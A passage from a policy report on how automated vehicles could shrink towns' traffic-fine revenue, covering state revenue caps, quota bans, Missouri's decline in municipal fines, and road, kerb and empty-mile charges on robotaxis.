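Fares could still be too high for daily use. By Woods's figures, nearly 80 percent of low-income adults live in a household with a vehicle. Someone who already owns a car pays for little more than fuel on an extra trip, while a robotaxi fare also has to help cover the vehicle, its empty miles and the company's staff.

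Where people live may affect whether they give up driving as much as their income does. Hired cars work best in dense cities, where one is usually nearby, so a poor driver in San Francisco might switch before a rich one in rural Georgia. The remaining drivers would then be disproportionately rural, and many would be poor and have no bus to take instead.

A robotaxi trip spares somebody the risk of a fine only if it replaces a human driver. A passenger who would otherwise have taken the bus wasn't at risk of a speeding ticket. If the passenger would have taken a taxi, the taxi driver avoids the risk of a ticket but loses the fare.

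## How can governments stop depending on fines?

A town has less reason to ticket its remaining human drivers if it can keep only a limited amount of the money from fines. Five states have set such limits, called revenue caps, and 25 have banned ticket quotas for local police. Few towns have had to give up money under the caps, and the best study of quota bans found no drop in ticketing.

Missouri's municipal courts collected two-thirds less in fines in fiscal 2024 than in fiscal 2014, though the state's cap was only one of several likely causes. Towns that lose this money need other income, some of which could come from charges on lawful driving by automated vehicles.

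### Revenue caps in five states

Under a revenue cap, a local government keeps the money from fines up to a set share of its revenue or budget and hands over all or most of the rest. The table draws on the Reason Foundation and, for Texas, the Texas Comptroller's *Revenue Object 3055*.

| State | Money that counts | Limit | Where the excess goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alabama | Traffic fines and penalties | 10% of the general operating budget | State funds for crime victims and fair trials |
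| Maryland | Speed-camera revenue, after programme costs | 10% of total revenue | State general fund |
| Missouri | Fines, court costs and forfeited bonds from minor traffic and ordinance violations | 20% of general operating revenue | Schools in the county |
| Utah | Traffic fines | 25% of the general fund budget | State transportation department, for local roads |
| Texas (places with under 5,000 people) | Fines for moving violations | 30% of the previous year's revenue, excluding federal money and bonds | The state, which takes all but $1 of each further fine |

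Alabama passed its cap in 2022, weeks after the news site AL.com reported that Brookside, a town of 1,253 people, got half of its $1.2 million budget from speeding tickets. The state's finance department told the Reason Foundation that it has received no excess money. A 2022 Houston Chronicle investigation found that only four Texas municipalities had to return excess money over five years. Utah's auditor found every municipality under the limit in fiscal 2023 and 2024.

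A lack of payments could mean that towns cut their fines to stay under the cap, that the cap is too high, or that nobody checks. Utah's most dependent city, Sunset, got about 15 percent of its general fund from traffic fines in 2024, so no town had to give up money under the 25 percent cap. In Texas, towns report their own figures, and a traffic lawyer told the Chronicle that this gives them a chance to avoid the rule.

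A town below its cap has as much reason to write tickets as it did before, because it still keeps its usual share of each one. A cap is also higher if fines count as revenue, as they do in Missouri, according to the statute on FindLaw. A town there with $1 million in other operating revenue can keep $250,000 in fines, which is 20 percent of the resulting $1.25 million.

Texas caps the fines a town can keep at 30 percent of its revenue, but it counts water and sewer bills and last year's fines as revenue. A town that collects $1 million a year in taxes and $1 million in water bills could therefore keep about $857,000 in fines every year, or 86 cents for each dollar of taxes. It could keep only half as much if the water bills didn't count.

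### How towns get around the limits

A cap that covers only some offences encourages towns to enforce the others, as Macks Creek did with parking tickets and Pagedale may have done with housing violations. Georgia's 35 percent test for speeding fines has a similar weakness, although a town that fails it faces an investigation instead of a cap. Warwick, a town of about 500 people, got roughly 65 percent of its budget from fines and forfeitures in 2022 and still passed, because much of the money came from other offences or from the fastest drivers, whose fines don't count.

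Arkansas and Oklahoma also investigate towns that exceed a threshold, and can impose a harsher penalty than a cap. In 2017 an Arkansas prosecutor ordered police in Damascus, a town of 385 people, to stop patrolling its main highway until the end of 2018. Oklahoma suspended Big Cabin's power to write tickets on US 69 in 2005, after finding that the town got 72 percent of its revenue from them. Such orders stop tickets written for revenue, but also any that were making the road safer. The orders may not last, either. Stringtown, Oklahoma, lost its authority more than once and resumed enforcement each time it could.

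Legislators sometimes weaken the limits after towns complain. In 2023 Arkansas stopped counting late fees and penalties for missing court toward its 30 percent limit, following complaints from Damascus and from Menifee, which had broken the limit.

The Reason Foundation proposes a cap that would be harder to avoid. It would limit what a government keeps from nearly all fines, court fees, late penalties and forfeitures to 10 to 15 percent of the general revenues in its audited accounts. Accounting standards define general revenues, so a town couldn't raise its limit by counting water bills as general revenues. Arkansas instead compares fines with spending, so a town can raise its threshold by spending more of its fine money.

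Under a 15-cent cap, Henderson, Louisiana, could have kept about $169,000 of the $1.51 million it collected in fines in fiscal 2023. It would have lost 37 percent of its total revenue, far more than the 10 percent it might lose if automated vehicles drove a quarter of all miles. Its unassigned savings would have covered the gap for about two and a half years, perhaps long enough to phase in a tax. If Henderson kept writing as many tickets under the cap, automation would at first reduce the state's revenue and not the town's, because the town would still collect much more than it could keep.

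### What happened in Missouri

Missouri's municipal courts collected $109.7 million in fines in fiscal 2014, according to *Dismantling Policing for Profit*, a law journal article. By fiscal 2024 the total was $37.6 million, according to Missouri Courts. Ferguson's court took in $105,038 in payments of all kinds that year, 96 percent less than the city collected in fines and fees in fiscal 2013. St. Ann's total had fallen 94 percent since 2014, and Pagedale's had fallen 74 percent since 2013.

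The state lowered its cap from 30 to 20 percent starting in January 2016, according to the Missouri Senate's *SB 5 Modifies distribution of traffic fines and court costs*. But fines had already fallen 28 percent by fiscal 2016, when the new limit had just begun to apply. A 20 percent cap also can't explain why Ferguson now gets less than 1 percent of its revenue from criminal fines and fees.

Local fine revenue fell by more than half in Missouri between 2014 and 2020 but barely changed across the country, so something in Missouri clearly made a difference. The federal investigation of Ferguson and lawsuits against several towns probably discouraged other towns from relying on fines. Missouri courts can also no longer charge extra when someone misses court over a minor traffic violation, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Missouri SB 572*, and a state supreme court rule now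 forbids them to jail people for non-payment without considering whether they can pay.

The fall may be slightly exaggerated. At least 20 municipal courts reported collecting nothing in 2024, possibly because they had closed or sent their cases elsewhere. If so, some of their fines may appear in other courts' accounts.

Missouri's legislators wanted a stricter limit of 12.5 percent for St. Louis County. Twelve of the county's municipalities and two taxpayers sued, and a court blocked the limit in 2016 because the state constitution restricts laws that single out one place, according to the Supreme Court of Missouri's *City of Normandy v. Kehoe* (2025). The legal test behind that ruling has since changed, but the Supreme Court let the block stand in April 2025. According to Bond Case Briefs' *City of Normandy v. Kehoe* (2025), it held that the state hadn't shown that keeping the block was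 unfair and had never challenged the declaration that the law was unconstitutional. The county's towns therefore have the same 20 percent cap as towns elsewhere in the state, although the Missouri Department of Revenue's *Excess Traffic Fines* still lists their cap as 12.5 percent.

### Why banning quotas has changed little

A quota ban stops police managers from requiring a set number of tickets, but the town still has a reason to want tickets because it keeps the money. In a 2017 survey by the Pew Research Center, 37 percent of police officers said their department had a formal or informal quota for arrests or tickets. The survey included officers in states without a ban, so this figure doesn't measure how many departments were breaking the law.

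*The Effect of Police Quota Laws* (Edwards and Rushin, 2024) tested whether bans on police quotas reduce ticketing. Using data on 32.6 million traffic stops, it compared state highway patrols in Illinois, Michigan, Rhode Island and Tennessee, which introduced or tightened bans between 2010 and 2015, with patrols in six states that had no bans. The share of stops that ended in a ticket rose by 5 to 7 percentage points in the four states relative to the others, from a typical rate of about 44 percent. That share should have fallen if the bans worked by removing unnecessary tickets.

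The number of tickets also rose, but estimates of the increase range from 54 to 391 per county per month depending on the statistical method, so its size is very uncertain. Edwards and Rushin got similar results when they left out Michigan, which already had a weaker ban.

These results come from state troopers, who don't work for a town that needs the money. A quota ban might have more effect on a small police force whose mayor has been demanding tickets, or it might have less, because the mayor could replace a written quota with hints about next year's budget.

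Utah banned formal ticket quotas in 2018, but in 2021 Michael Castro, the police chief in the town of Mantua, said the mayor had fired him for refusing to make officers write three to five tickets a day. He said officials expected tickets to fund about $110,000 of the department's $195,000 budget. A corporal who resigned within days complained that the job had made him "part of a revenue stream".

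Many state laws against ticket quotas still leave room for pressure on officers to write tickets. Seven states let departments consider ticket numbers in an officer's evaluation as long as they aren't the only criterion. Eighteen specify no penalty for breaking the ban and no procedure for officers to report a quota. Ohio's 2025 law is stronger because it lets officers report quotas anonymously and requires the attorney general to investigate within a year. Pennsylvania voids tickets written under a quota, which gives drivers a reason to expose the quota and takes away the town's profit.

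### Sending the money somewhere else

A state could remove the incentive more completely by taking all of a town's fine revenue, including any below a cap. *Dismantling Policing for Profit* argues that Missouri should send this money to a state education fund. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Should Reduce or Eliminate Criminal Fines and Fees* suggests returning it to local governments under a formula set in advance.

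If a state pooled fine revenue and divided it among local governments by population, for example, a town with 0.1 percent of the state's residents would get back a tenth of a cent from each dollar it collected. The town would have almost no reason to write extra tickets, but local governments as a group would lose nothing. Towns that now depend on fines would still lose heavily, because they collect far more than their share.

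North Carolina's experience is a reason for caution. Counties there wrote more tickets after their revenue fell, even though the fines go to local schools. The counties help to fund those schools, so they can still benefit from the fines. Paying the fines into a state education fund would weaken that incentive, because each county's fines would be a tiny part of the total. But the state would then have a reason to raise fines, and it has the power to do so.

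Taking all the fine money away from towns could also reduce enforcement that people want. A town pays for the officer, the patrol car and perhaps the court hearing. If it gets nothing back, it may leave speeding enforcement to the state police, and the Massachusetts studies suggest that fewer tickets mean more crashes. A state could avoid this by paying towns for patrols on dangerous roads, as long as the payment didn't depend on the number of tickets.

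Closing small municipal courts would separate towns from the judges who hear their cases and take away some of the extra fine revenue that these courts bring in. The Reason Foundation suggests that states consider doing this in towns with fewer than, say, 5,000 or 10,000 residents, and send their cases to county or regional courts. Residents might have to travel further for a hearing, although online hearings could help.

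The main objection to removing fine revenue is that small towns use it for basic services. The Reason Foundation replies that similar towns manage without a court, and that a town which can't survive without its own court's fines is evidence of the problem. That may be a good argument against the court, but Poulan would still need another way to pay for its police and its loss-making water system. Geoff Neill, who lobbies for California's local governments, told Pew that counties "have essentially no budget flexibility at all". A state that removes fine revenue could let towns raise other taxes, or give them a grant that shrinks over several years.

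The Conference of State Court Administrators, which represents the officials who run state court systems, wants governments to fund courts from general revenue instead of fees. This would change little in a town like Henderson if the town funded its own court, because most of the money it can spend freely comes from fines. State funding would make more difference. Arkansas moved towards it in 2025, when it ended local contributions to district judges' salaries and limited local governments to half of the district courts' filing fees and standard court costs.

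A government that abolishes court fees has to replace less money than it bills defendants, because many people never pay. Counties that researchers studied in Texas and New Mexico collected 59 percent of what they charged from 2012 to 2018. Oklahoma abolished six court-related fees in 2025, after a study found that they cost more to collect than they brought in.

### Charging automated vehicles for lawful use

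Even perfectly obedient vehicles would pay a charge for using the road or the kerb. Some governments already collect charges and taxes that could apply to automated vehicles:

| Place | What people pay for | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oregon | Miles driven, in a voluntary programme | 1.5 cents a mile when it began in 2015 |
| New Zealand | Distance driven in an electric car | NZ$76 per 1,000 km from April 2024, or about 12 New Zealand cents a mile |
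| New York City | Entering the busiest part of Manhattan | $9 a day for cars at peak times from January 2025, or $1.50 a trip in an app-hailed car |
| San Francisco | Ride-hailing trips, including driverless ones | 3.25% of the fare for a private ride, 1.5% for a shared one |

New York's toll raised more than $500 million in its first year, over 40 percent of what the city collected in fines and fees in 2022. But the money goes to the transit authority, so it doesn't replace the city's fines. San Francisco expected its tax on rides, which began in 2020, to raise $30 million to $35 million a year. On a $20 private robotaxi ride, the tax is 65 cents, more than six times what the city gets per trip from Waymo's parking fines.

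A very small mileage charge would cover the fine revenue lost nationwide. If automated vehicles drove a quarter of all American miles, charging them a quarter of a cent per mile would raise about $2.1 billion a year, as much as local governments would lose. States would probably need to charge more, because electric cars also bring in no fuel tax.

The same charge would do little for Henderson. Suppose that 40,000 vehicles a day drive two miles through the town and a quarter of them are automated. The town would lose $378,000 in fines, but charging those automated vehicles a quarter of a cent a mile would bring in only about $18,000. Replacing the whole loss would take more than 5 cents a mile, over 20 times the national rate. Drivers on most of the interstate pay nothing to local governments, but Henderson has been collecting an average of $847 per resident from the few drivers it stops.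 No reasonable road charge would replace those fines, so the town would need taxes, state aid or a smaller budget.

Kerb charges suit big cities better, because robotaxis stop there often. If half of Waymo's California trips in 2025 were in San Francisco, its cars picked up or dropped off passengers there about a million times a month. A charge of 25 cents a stop would raise $250,000 a month, nearly five times what the company pays in parking fines. In return, the city could turn some parking spaces into legal stopping places for the cars, which would reduce both illegal stops and fines.

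Charges for empty trips are still mostly proposals. Waymo's cars average about 50,000 miles a year, and nearly half of their miles in California are driven without a rider, so a charge of 10 cents per empty mile would cost the company about $2,400 a year per car. The charge would also give Waymo a reason to keep its cars closer to their next passengers, which would reduce both congestion and the revenue from the charge. Like a fine, a charge meant to change behaviour raises less money when it works, as London found with its emission zone. A city that needs steady income would do better to charge for all miles or stops, and add a higher rate for empty ones only to discourage them.

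Revenue from any of these charges could fall if people travelled less or if fleets moved their empty cars outside the city. Passengers who have done nothing wrong also have to pay them. But a small charge on everyone is easier to pay than a $234 ticket, and governments can collect it without catching an offender.

### Budgeting for money that may disappear

Governments can prepare for a fall in fines by treating them as temporary income. A town might budget for only the lowest annual amount it collected in the past five years and save anything above that for one-off costs, such as resurfacing a road. If fines then dropped, it would postpone the resurfacing instead of laying off an officer. Alexandria, Virginia, has done something similar by budgeting for less camera revenue than it had recently collected.

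A low forecast also puts less pressure on the police. Louisiana and Texas ban quotas but let councils ask their courts how much money they expect to collect. The Reason Foundation points out that an ordinary forecast could start to work like a quota, especially in a small town where fines pay for the police. In Ferguson, officials asked the police chief to meet the forecast.

No service, however worthwhile, should depend entirely on fines. Toronto used speed-camera money for school crossing guards and had to find another source when the province banned the cameras. The Reason Foundation gives the same warning about the excess revenue that states take under a revenue cap, because a successful cap would leave less of it each year. Sending the excess to a large existing fund is safer than creating a programme that depends on it.

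### Could budget pressure reverse the reforms?

At least 25 states have repealed some fees since 2017, according to Pew. Many did so when federal pandemic aid and growing tax revenue made the lost revenue easy to absorb. In July 2026 Pew warned that the conditions that once pushed governments towards fines were returning: less federal support, slower growth in state tax revenue and widespread property tax cuts. It cited a 2019 analysis that found the places most reliant on fines were often those with the deepest cuts in state funding after the Great Recession.

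The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities expects federal cuts to tempt some legislators to raise fines and fees, and recommends raising taxes on corporations and wealthy people instead. Higher fines and fees may not bring in much, since Boddupalli reports that 55 percent of adults with costs from a court case or time in jail in 2024 still owed fines or fees.

So far, states have mostly avoided turning back to the courts for revenue, and some are considering further cuts to court fines and fees. Arkansas and Indiana are reviewing all of theirs, while Montana, North Dakota and Utah are studying the subject before their 2027 legislative sessions.
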